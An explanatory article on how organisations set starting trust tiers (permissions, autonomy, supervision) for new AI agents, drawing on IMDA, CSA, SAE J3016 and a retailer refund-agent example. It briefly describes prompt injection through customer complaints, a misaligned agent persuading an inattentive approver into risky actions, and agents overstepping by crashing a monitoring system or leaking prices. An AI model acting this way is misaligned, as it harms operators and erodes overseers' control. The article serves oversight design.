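# Trust tiers for newly deployed AI agents: who sets the starting level and on what grounds

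## What a trust tier is and why a new agent needs one

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. While a chatbot can explain a shop's returns policy, an agent can look up the order, work out that the shop owes the customer money, and send the payment. An organisation using an agent therefore has to decide what it may access, how much it may do without a person's approval, and how closely people will watch it. A trust tier is a named level that sets all three. The starting tier is the level an agent holds in a given deployment before it has done any work there.

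The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the research literature, found that the leading companies' definitions differ too. OpenAI's stresses tasks that the system accomplishes independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own process and use of tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent system more mechanically, as typically at least one generative model plus the surrounding software that equips it with tools. (The guide writes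 "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI".) This description is the most useful for thinking about tiers, because an organisation can restrict the software even when it has no control over the model.

Several parties are involved. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent into use; EU law and Singapore's framework call it the "deployer". The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks or relies on its output. IMDA also lists platform providers, tool providers and app developers, and notes that one organisation may play several roles, as when a company builds an agent in-house and then deploys it.

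### Action-space and autonomy

Singapore's framework separates two properties of an agent that people often lump together, and it helps to picture them as two dials.

An agent's action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions it has on them. An agent that can only run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, has a small action-space. Access to the company's databases enlarges it, and permission to change records as well as read them enlarges it further. "Computer use" agents, whose main tool is a whole computer and browser, have the largest action-spaces. They can take any action a person could take at the same screen, without anyone having to define each tool.

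Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without a person's approval. It depends partly on the agent's instructions, since a detailed operating procedure leaves it far less to decide than an instruction to use its own judgement. It also depends on how closely people oversee the agent. At one end of IMDA's range, a person reviews and approves every action. At the next level, the agent needs approval only at significant steps, such as a payment, and at the level after that, only at critical steps or failures. At the other end it needs no approval, though someone may audit the work afterwards. An approval gate is any point where the agent must stop until a person agrees.

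IMDA illustrates the two dials with a software engineering agent in four settings:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees file directory listings; needs approval to read specific files; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step and/or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose issues; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests, and deploys features and fixes independently |

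The most and least cautious corners are easy to identify, but the other two are harder to rank. An agent in one of them can read anything but cannot make changes, while an agent in the other can make many changes, but only with a person's approval. A single scale from "low trust" to "high trust" would have to put one above the other, and the right order depends on whether the operator worries more about exposed data or broken systems.

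*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft by authors from universities, industry and the AI benchmarking body MLCommons. They write that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but that access to sensitive data can materially raise the read-only agent's risk. In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has a fair amount of autonomy but very little authority, by which he means permissions and system access. He treats autonomy and authority as design choices, so it makes sense to ask who should make them.

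The third setting is supervision, which covers how people watch an agent through logs, alerts and sampled audits. Unlike approval gates, these do not stop the agent. An agent that issues payments alone under daily review is in a different position from one that issues the same payments with nobody looking. A trust tier therefore sets action-space, autonomy and supervision together. Published scales combine them in much the same way. For instance, *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes a scale for automated software releases that runs from an agent that only recommends to one that acts fully under continuous audit and a kill switch.

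### What "trust" runs together

A manager who says she trusts a new agent could mean that it is capable of doing the job, that it will reliably stay within its instructions, that it has permission to act, or that it doesn't need supervision. A trust tier directly sets only permission and supervision. The agent's capability and reliability help determine which tier is sensible.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from ExxonMobil staff, rates an agent's capability, meaning what it can do regardless of what it is permitted to do, on one five-level scale and the autonomy the company allows it on another. The capability rating limits how much autonomy the agent can be given. Within that limit, its level depends on risk, whether people can reverse its actions, and how much accountability the organisation will accept.

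Their main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. They rate it at the fourth capability level because it can plan and complete a compound job such as "find and fix data gaps". The company runs it one level lower, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. They add that the same system could run a level lower still, only recommending repairs, and keep the same capability rating. A second system could carry out tasks but only advises oil-field engineers, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down the well. This is a company's own account of two deployments, and the authors leave evaluation across further applications to future work. It shows that one large firm can keep the two ratings apart in practice, but not whether the firm picked the right levels.

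Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent will operate within its intended bounds and limits. A very capable agent can still be unreliable. For example, it might settle ninety-nine complaints well but email the hundredth customer's file to a stranger. Under their proposal, an agent that fails a minimum safety condition would not receive a certificate of reliability, however good its average task performance.

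An agent's permissions are what its operator allows, and they should hold even when the agent attempts something else. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has made it a design principle for agent identity to keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. IMDA similarly advises using access controls that prevent the agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt that tells it not to.

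Supervision is how closely people watch an agent, and the agent's configuration can be a poor guide to it. Suppose an agent must get approval for every material action, but the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex. Hsu and colleagues would classify that deployment one autonomy tier higher, whatever the software settings. This seems right, because reflexive approval mostly delays the agent's actions without checking them.

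### The refund agent

For example, a retailer might buy a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, applies the returns policy and works out what, if anything, the retailer owes the customer. The retailer could deploy it at any of three tiers.

At the lowest tier, the agent only drafts replies. It may propose a refund, but an employee edits and sends the message and makes any payment. At the middle tier, the agent issues refunds of up to $50 by itself and passes larger ones to an employee, while a supervisor reviews a sample of the small ones each week. At the highest tier, the agent issues refunds of any size, and staff audit the log afterwards.

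The model is equally skilled at reading a complaint in all three cases, but its tier differs. Moving from drafts to refunds of up to $50 changes every part of the tier at once: the agent gains a payment tool, it no longer needs approval for small payments, and people check its work afterward instead of beforehand. Moving from $50 to any refund may only require removing one limit in the payment system, but it raises the largest possible single mistake from $50 to the price of the most expensive item the shop sells.

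The cap limits each refund but not the total, so a thousand mistaken refunds of $50 would still cost $50,000. A developer's post on Shopify's community forum, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, proposes a remedy. The developer was building an agent to issue refunds of up to about $200 and wanted merchants to feel comfortable removing manual approval. The plan combined a hard limit per action with an automatic pause after a run of errors and an auditable receipt for each action. One forum post is thin evidence of what the industry does, but it shows that the example is realistic. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that OpenAI advises having agents hand high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person, and planning for human intervention early in deployment.

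In this example, the agent's skill carries over from one tier to the next, but the evidence of its reliability may not. Six months of good drafts show that its proposals were sound while an employee read each one. They are weaker evidence of what will happen once customers discover that the agent pays refunds without review, because some will then write complaints to take advantage of that. The refund limit also depends on the agent's reliability if the retailer merely instructs it never to refund more than $50. If the payment system rejects larger refunds, the limit holds even when the agent misbehaves.

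### Why the starting tier is a problem of its own

Much of the writing on trust in agents describes how trust grows. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) holds that agents earn it through consistent, observable and reliable performance. That is a reasonable basis for promotion (moving an agent to a higher tier after deployment) and demotion (moving it to a lower one), but it doesn't help set an agent's starting tier. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, the software-release proposal mentioned above, requires 85% accuracy over 30 decisions before an agent leaves the bottom tier, and a newly deployed agent has made no decisions.

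More formal rules have the same gap. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes a readiness score, g, from an agent's current trust, stability and risk, and a function σ converts the score into one of six authorization levels, from 0 to 5. When readiness falls sharply between one interval and the next, the new level is

a_t = min(a_{t−1}, σ(g_t)),

that is, the lower of the agent's previous level and the level that its score now supports. At the very start there is no previous level, so the rule sets a_0 = σ(g_0). Someone must therefore supply a value for trust before the agent has done anything to deserve or forfeit it. The levels are also abstract. The simulation attaches no concrete permissions to them and leaves that assignment as a deployment decision. For the retailer, the rule could say when to move the refund agent down from level 3. It could not say that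 the agent should begin at level 3, or that level 3 means $50.

The operator also cannot put off choosing a starting level until evidence arrives, because an agent running with any credentials already has some level of access, whether or not anyone chose it. An agent that runs under an employee's account can inherit that employee's access, which was granted to a person with other duties. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, says he would give agents minimal privileges and would not give one his own. His position follows least privilege, the rule that an agent or person gets only the access the task requires. Product defaults can also determine the starting level, and some, such as those of the open-source assistant OpenClaw, are permissive.

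Access that nobody chose is likely to become more common as more people build agents. Hsu and colleagues cite a report by the bank BNY that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform, though that platform has its own process for approving releases. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, predicts that employees will make agents inside their own workflows and that useful ones will spread from team to team. It recommends formal authorization once such an agent begins to interact with enterprise systems, operate across teams or take consequential actions. By then, the agent may have been working for some time with access that nobody reviewed. Hsu and colleagues assign the status "U", for unprofiled, to agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. They treat this status as a finding that requires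 the institution to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

An agent may arrive with a record from elsewhere, such as the developer's tests or another customer's experience, but that record is evidence about a different configuration. Hsu and colleagues point out that the same product poses a different risk in a sandbox with read-only credentials than it does with credentials for live systems. An agent can also become new again. Under their scheme, a changed model or a more consequential type of action ordinarily voids the earlier assurance. If the retailer's supplier swaps the underlying model in March, some of what the retailer learned by February no longer applies, and the question of which tier the agent should start in is partly open again.

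Choosing a starting tier requires first deciding what receives the tier, and the available proposals disagree on this. The World Economic Forum authorizes a particular deployment in a particular workflow. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches trust to single skills, so one sales agent can qualify leads with full autonomy but negotiate contracts only under much tighter limits. A second question is who assigns the tier. The refund agent's developer ships it with defaults, the retailer configures it, the retailer's staff and customers live with the results, and an outside authority may also have views. Whoever assigns the tier must justify it without relying on the agent's record in that deployment, because there isn't one yet.

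## What exactly receives the tier: the agent, the workflow or the single action

Most published scales for agents have four to six levels, ranging from close human control to very little. They differ in what they grade, which may be the role left to the user, the whole agent, an application, a skill, or a kind of action. A retailer that reports its refund agent is "at level 3" therefore has to say which scale it means and what the level covers.

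### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the user's involvement. It names its five levels after what the user still has to do. The last column below applies these definitions to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The refund agent at this level |
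|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, calling on the agent for help | An employee handles the complaint and asks the agent to summarise the order history or suggest wording |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The employee works out the amount and leaves the reply to the agent |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent handles the case but asks whether a loyal customer deserves an exception |
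| L4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is blocked or needs sign-off | The agent pays up to $50 and stops for anything larger |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays any amount |

"Operator" has an unusual meaning here. It is a user who directs every step, not the organisation that puts the agent to work.

The scale also needs some adjustment before a retailer can use it. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a refund case is the customer. Letting customers approve their own refunds provides no safeguard, so the retailer has to read "user" as the employee responsible for the case.

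A bigger limitation is that the roles don't cover money or data. If the retailer raised the cap from $50 to $500, its staff would still be approvers and the agent would still be at L4. Feng and colleagues cover these with a separate concept, agency, which roughly matches IMDA's action-space. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, makes much the same distinction in its security guidance.

### Can an organisation set autonomy separately from capability?

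Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, could handle the same request at each of the five levels. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. This is a thought experiment, but the claim is hard to dispute, because anyone can add an approval gate to a capable agent, and a mediocre agent can run unattended if its job is simple enough. The ExxonMobil systems that Zheng and colleagues hold one level below their capability rating are working examples.

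An organisation setting the level still has to consider what the agent is capable of, because a more capable agent may do more harm with the same permissions. Oso's *You can’t secure what you can’t categorize* (2026) recounts a story from a large gaming company whose agent helped investigate faults in live systems. The agent had permission to query the company's monitoring system, and it worked well for weeks. Then, on a hard problem, it sent so many queries that the monitoring system crashed. Cooke's *Why agentic AI demands a new approach to enterprise security* gives a hypothetical case in which an employee asks an agent to "organize customer communications" and it emails confidential prices to the wrong contact without exceeding its access rights.

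Oso and Proofpoint, Cooke's employer, are both vendors, so neither account is independent evidence. The accounts illustrate that permissions alone don't limit harm. They are weaker support for the idea that capability increases harm, since better judgement would have prevented both mistakes. Greater capability probably prevents some harms and makes others possible. A stronger refund agent will misread fewer complaints, but if it may write freely to customers, it can also negotiate, offer exceptions and make promises that a weaker agent wouldn't attempt.

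Greater capability can also weaken an approval gate, because the gate offers less protection against a more persuasive agent. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop a misaligned agent, one with an objective contrary to its user's, from gradually convincing an inattentive approver to accept risky actions.

Their proposed method for measuring autonomy also reintroduces capability. An evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it passes, it counts as L5. If it doesn't, a person starts giving approvals and rejections, as at L4, then feedback, as at L3, and so on until the agent passes. Its level is the one that matches the least help it needed to pass. The score doesn't distinguish between an agent that needs help because its designers made it stop and ask and one that isn't good enough to finish alone. With a better model, the same design could score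 a higher level.

The level is therefore a free choice, but whether it is sensible depends partly on capability. An operator should revisit it when the model changes, even if every permission stays the same. Feng and colleagues include this in their proposal for third-party autonomy certificates, which a change of model, tools or environment could invalidate.

### The whole agent or the application

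The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), gives one level to the whole agent. The framework is an open specification that organisations may adopt, not a regulation, and a company called MassiveScale.AI offers training and certification for it. It has four levels, named after jobs:

- **Intern:** reads, analyses and reports, but can't change records, send messages or start workflows.
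- **Junior:** recommends actions and drafts content, and acts only after a person approves.
- **Senior:** carries out approved types of action within set limits and notifies people afterwards.
- **Principal:** runs its own domain and passes only unusual cases to a person.

An agent is meant to start as an Intern and move up. The Alliance lists drafting customer-service replies as a Junior task and processing refunds "within limits" as a Senior one, so the draft-only agent would be a Junior and the $50 agent a Senior. An agent that could issue refunds of any size would presumably have to be a Principal.

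People who cite "the CSA levels" may mean either of two scales on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, the Agentic Trust Framework or *Levels of Autonomy*. At Level 1 of *Levels of Autonomy*, an agent can act once a person approves each action, while a Level 1 agent in the Agentic Trust Framework, called an Intern, can't change anything.

Job titles are easy to remember, but each one covers several permissions. The retailer would call its agent a Senior because it pays small refunds, but Senior agents are also allowed to start other workflows, use credentials and coordinate with other agents, and the retailer may want none of this. The framework does call for a list of permitted resources and actions, a limit on each transaction, and limits on cumulative impact. A retailer that adopted the titles without these restrictions would have a much weaker scheme.

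Zheng and colleagues grade the application, meaning one or more agents together with the data, tools and procedures around them. Their Allowed Autonomy Level is the amount of accountability the organisation is willing to accept for it, so each level describes a kind of failure that the organisation would have to answer for:

- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for single tasks and corrects its errors directly.
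- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent only advises, so the danger is that a person acts on bad advice.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision, and a failure is now an unwanted action.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits but don't supervise the steps, and failures mostly come from bad design.
- **A5, "mind off":** people only set policy, and a failure is one of governance.

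They expect most real applications to fall between A1 and A3. The draft-only refund agent belongs at A2, and one that pays any amount without approval belongs at A4. The $50 agent is harder to place. At A3, an action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it, or a way to limit the damage. A retailer can't easily take back money it has paid to a customer, so the agent qualifies for A3 only if the cap and the weekly sample count as limiting the damage, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether they do.

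Grading the application helps when several agents work together. Zheng and colleagues rate each agent in the drilling-data system at the third capability level but the whole system at the fourth, because together the agents find a gap, diagnose its cause and start the repair. Grading the agents only separately would have understated what the system could do. Grading the application also helps when one agent has two jobs. If the retailer later used its refund agent to reorder stock, that would be a second application with its own level.

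According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026), the security non-profit OWASP sorts deployments by type, from tools that staff adopt without approval to agents that an organisation builds itself. It compares the type with the maturity of the organisation's governance. The refund agent would stay in the same category whether its limit was $50 or $5,000. The comparison can help a retailer decide whether it is ready for a type of agent, but not how large a refund the agent may pay.

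### The skill or the kind of action

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) attaches the tier to a single skill, as does *The Agentic Company OS*. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, which develops software for this purpose. In their scheme, each skill starts in an observe-only state. At L0 the agent writes drafts in isolation and a person reviews all of them. At L1 its outputs are intended for real use, but a person must approve each one. At L2 the agent uses the skill independently under continuous monitoring.

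To decide on promotion, they measure how often people have to correct the agent. For a window W of consecutive outputs from one skill, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = (outputs that a person had to correct) / (all outputs in W).

From L0 upwards, a skill can move up only if its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling. If the company has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if the correction rate rises too far.

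Taken literally, the rule means that a skill that has never needed a correction can never move up, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja point out the more serious problem that a low rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring reviewers, with occasional planted checks. Their pilot, which they present as an illustration, used 40 to 60 prompts per arm and had an AI model score the drafts. It didn't test whether per-skill tiers prevent harm.

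For the retailer, this scheme keeps evidence about different skills separate. A thousand polite replies are little evidence that the agent can spot a fraudulent complaint, so the agent could write replies at L2 while an employee still endorsed every refund decision at L1. But sending money takes no skill beyond working out how much the shop owes, and a tier for that skill doesn't show how much the retailer could lose.

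*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) assigns an autonomy level to each class of action within a workflow. Each workflow has a row in a table, and the row lists these levels along with who answers for the agent's actions, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. Zeltser, a security specialist, wrote the guide for leaders of security teams, but he says it can be adapted to other work, such as paying invoices.

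His summary for the training organisation SANS lists the five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and explains why they need separate levels. A wrong read can expose data, and a wrong write may be recoverable at a cost. Nobody can unsend a message, an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices, and a deletion may be permanent. In his example, an agent that removes phishing emails can read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion.

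The levels run from Manual, where a person does everything, through Advisory (the agent recommends), Supervised (it acts after approval) and Conditional (it acts within limits) to Independent (a person audits afterwards). Zeltser considers the step from Supervised to Conditional the largest, because Conditional is the first level at which the agent can act without approval for each action. The $50 refund agent might have this row:

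| Class | Example | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening the complaint and the order history | Independent |
| Write | Marking an order as returned | Conditional |
| Send | Replying to the customer | Supervised |
| Spend | Paying the refund | Conditional, up to $50 |
| Delete | Removing a customer's record | Manual |

Filling in the row shows that the original description is incomplete. "Refunds of up to $50" sets a spending limit but doesn't specify whether the agent may send its own replies or delete a record. A retailer thinking only about money could easily leave both to the product's defaults.

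### The precedent of driving automation

Zeltser adapted his levels from the best-known scale of this kind, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation).

SAE levels apply to the feature in use, not to the car. A single car could have cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. Because the level alone doesn't fully describe a feature, SAE also requires a statement of the conditions that features at Levels 1 to 4 are designed for, such as road type, speed and weather. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, and SAE notes that this is technically easier than Level 3 on open roads in bad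 weather. Similarly, letting an agent refund $10 phone cases unsupervised may be safer than letting it refund laptops under supervision.

J3016 states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE's reason is that no complete set of tests could identify or verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to show what it designed the feature to do, typically drawing on what it learned in development and testing. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the US policy of September 2016 made manufacturers responsible for determining the level, and that the road-safety regulator would advise them if it disagreed.

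The level reflects the intended design, so actual use doesn't change it. A feature designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep in the driver's seat, SAE still classifies that user as the person ready to take over.

A sleeping driver doesn't change a vehicle's J3016 level, which works because J3016 is a vocabulary. SAE says that it imposes no requirements and that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. A trust tier grants permission, so it has to reflect the supervision an agent actually gets. Under Hsu and colleagues' rule on reflexive approval, a supervisor who approves actions reflexively, the equivalent of the sleeping driver, does change the agent's level.

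Having the manufacturer assign the level also works poorly for AI agents. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to enforce their own operating limits, which a car manufacturer can build in. An agent's developer often can't do the same because it doesn't know which databases and payment systems a customer will connect. The more useful lesson from cars is to grade the feature and state its operating conditions.

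### Coarse labels or fine ones

A single label can hide a dangerous permission, but a detailed scheme takes more work. An organisation with 20 workflows and five classes of action has 100 levels to set, and whoever sets them will probably start copying earlier entries. Zheng and colleagues warn that people will apply an overly complex framework inconsistently or ignore it, especially when lawyers and risk staff have to use it as well as engineers.

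The organisation would have fewer than 100 levels to set, though, because Zeltser asks for rows only where the agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, and suggests that a first matrix could have just two or three rows. If six of the 20 workflows qualified, there would be 30 levels to set, some of them trivial because the agent cannot spend or delete anything. The organisation would have to repeat the work, because every row has an expiry date.

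Grading each action separately takes more decisions about levels, but it can also mean fewer interruptions later. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at Dariel, says that approving every step by hand usually uses up the time a team hoped to save. He would have people set the thresholds and approve the decisions that matter most. A retailer that grades by action can let its agent look up orders freely while requiring approval for large refunds. If it gives the whole agent one cautious level, employees have to approve the lookups too.

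Fine grading also has a weakness, because permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Letting an agent read price lists seems reasonable, and so does letting it email customers, but the combination makes the leak in Cooke's example possible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* partly addresses this with a coarser grid of nine categories, which combines three kinds of data access (read-only, write-only, and read/write) with three levels of agency. Read/write is treated separately because such an agent can both discover information and act on it. Nine categories are manageable, but "write" then covers both correcting a customer's address and deleting the account.

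Even five classes can be too coarse. The gaming company's agent overwhelmed the monitoring system while using a read permission. A cap on queries per minute would have helped, but grading that permission separately would not have helped if the grader assumed that the worst a read can do is expose data.

The case for any of these units still rests on reasoning, company experience and anecdotes, but the reasoning favours setting permissions by class of action within each workflow, with numerical limits where they matter. An organisation can still summarise the result with a label such as "Senior", provided the label is based on the agent's most dangerous permission rather than its most common activity. For example, if an agent reads a thousand complaints for every refund it pays, its label should reflect its ability to pay refunds.

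## How the deployment context is turned into a tier

A retailer that sets a level for each class of action still needs a reason for each level, such as why its refund agent can pay $50 alone but needs approval to reply to a customer. Most published methods base the level on the deployment context: the task, the data, the connected systems, the people affected and the supervision around the agent. They rate the context on several factors and convert the ratings into a tier. The methods use similar factors but convert the ratings differently, and the choice of conversion can move the same agent from the lowest risk tier to the highest.

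### Singapore's factors

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how severe the harm would be) and likelihood (how probable it is). Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, lists factors under each. The middle columns below condense IMDA's examples, and the last column applies each factor to the refund agent.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
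| **Impact:** domain | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions | Pays out money, mostly in small amounts |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees personal data, and may store it between sessions | Reads names, addresses and order histories |
| External systems | Uses sandboxed or internal tools | Sends data to other companies' services | Connects to a payment provider |
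| Scope of action | Reads, with a few fixed tools | Writes, or controls a whole computer | Has few tools, but one of them pays |
| Reversibility | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing outsiders or entering a contract | The shop can't easily recover a refund |
| **Likelihood:** autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself | Depends on the tier |
| Task complexity | Listing the action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy | Applies a returns policy to untidy complaints |
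| Outside content | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web | Reads whatever customers write |
| Third-party supply | Built and maintained in-house | Bought from a vendor that discloses little | Bought from a supplier |
| System complexity | One agent working through a sequence | Several agents deciding together | One agent |

External systems appear under both headings because they create two dangers. An agent that sends data to another company's service can leak the data or overload the service, which increases the possible impact. An agent that reads outside material can pick up a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in the material, which makes a failure more likely. The refund agent is exposed to this even if it never browses the web, because it reads complaints written by customers, some of whom want money they aren't owed. IMDA recommends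 "taint tracing", which means mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. For the refund agent, the trace would run from the complaint form to the payment tool.

IMDA's reversibility factor covers only whether people can easily undo the changes an agent makes to data and systems. Nobody can undo the leak of a customer file, but the leak changes nothing in the database, so it would count under sensitive data instead. An organisation that scored only reversibility could therefore rate a read-only agent as harmless.

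Some factors also overlap. IMDA notes that a system can become complex because it combines a difficult task with high autonomy, and both are already on the list. Adding up scores for every factor would count the same danger more than once.

The framework is official guidance, but it gives no scores, weights or thresholds, so two organisations could agree about every factor and still choose different tiers. It supports two designs for payments. It lists payments of any size among the irreversible actions that can call for human approval, but elsewhere it describes an agent that, like the $50 agent, needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

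IMDA also says some tasks don't suit an agent and are better done by ordinary software that follows fixed rules. If the retailer always refunds parcels that the courier reports lost, a short program can pay those refunds, and nobody has to choose a tier for that task.

### Autonomy as both input and output

IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that make errors more likely, and advises organisations to limit it, among other things, once they have assessed the risk. So the risk score is supposed to help determine an agent's autonomy, which is already one of the score's inputs.

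This can lead a retailer to add a safeguard and then wrongly remove it. Suppose the retailer plans to let the agent pay any refund by itself. High autonomy raises the likelihood of error, so the overall risk is rated high and the retailer adds an approval gate. When it assesses the new design, autonomy is low and so is the risk. A manager who sees only the new score could conclude that the agent doesn't need the gate. Both scores may be correct, but the second is low because of the gate, so it doesn't justify removing the gate.

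The same problem affects action-space. Scope of action and access to external systems are inputs to the assessment, and the organisation is then supposed to limit the agent's tools in response.

One way to handle this is for someone to propose a tier and for the organisation to assess the agent at that tier, tightening the limits until it can accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after the safeguards). IMDA's process can work this way. But the organisation then only accepts or rejects tiers that somebody has suggested, so the first suggestion matters a lot. Two retailers could both call their residual risk tolerable even though one started from "any refund" and tightened to $500, while the other started from drafts and loosened to $50.

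In another approach, which IMDA includes as a case study, the drug company MSD sorts proposed agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, data and human oversight. Proposals at the lowest levels get a light review, those at the middle levels get an AI impact assessment, and those at the highest go to enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. The level determines only how much scrutiny a proposal gets, and reviewers still have to decide whether to approve it.

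The opposite approach is to rate the work before deciding how much autonomy the agent will have. Autonomy is then purely an output.

### Dayos's IT tickets

IMDA's clearest example of rating the work first comes from Dayos, an enterprise software company based in Singapore. Dayos sells Hero, a platform for agents that automate back-office work on systems such as Oracle and Workday, and used it to replace ServiceNow for its own internal IT requests. A Hero agent now reads every ticket, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

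Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket against three questions:

1. If the agent gets this wrong, how bad is it?
2. Can anyone undo the action?
3. Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket | No engineer is involved, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of tickets biweekly |
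| 2: moderate severity, partially reversible | 30% | Chart-of-accounts updates, corrections to integration mappings, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, queries connected systems, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix | An engineer must sign off before anything runs |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing | People do the work |

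For every Tier 1 action, the agent records a confidence score and its reasoning, including how it classified the ticket. The reviewer audits these records. Dayos argues that checking afterwards is enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible. It says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions if safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection prove effective.

The method suits a new agent because its three questions can be answered without a track record. An IT manager can say how bad a failed production deployment would be without knowing how often the agent would cause one. The tiers also apply to kinds of work rather than to the agent as a whole, which matches the conclusion of the previous section.

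Some of the classifications are questionable, though. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can reset it again, but it can't undo the impostor's access to anything they read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming. It is also unclear why "access requests" are in Tier 1 while "permission modifications" are in Tier 3, since granting access usually means changing permissions. Dayos may separate routine requests from sensitive ones, but its published account doesn't explain how.

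The line matters because the agent apparently decides what type of ticket it has received. Dayos (2026) says in a press release that access controls on the tools block unauthorised calls whatever the agent's reasoning. That should limit the harm from some misclassifications, because an agent with no deployment tool can't deploy anything even if it mistakes a deployment request for a status enquiry. But the controls wouldn't help with an improper access request if the agent has the tool for granting access.

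The case study is the company's own account, and it doesn't report how many Tier 1 tickets the audits found to be wrong or how often engineers rejected a Tier 2 proposal. Dayos also has a commercial interest, since the press release advertises Hero from $60,000 a year. The 60% figure is uncertain too. In a June release, Dayos (2026) says that the agent resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously, whereas the case study says that Tier 1 makes up 60% of all tickets and is fully automated. If both figures are right, the agent resolves only 36% of all tickets alone, though the June wording may just be careless.

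Dayos also doesn't explain how it combines the three scores. In its table, severity rises as reversibility falls, so the scores always point to the same tier. In real tasks, they can point to different tiers. For example, emailing a customer the wrong opening hours does little harm, but the email can't be unsent. A method that covers such cases needs a rule for combining conflicting scores.

### TrustX's twelve dimensions

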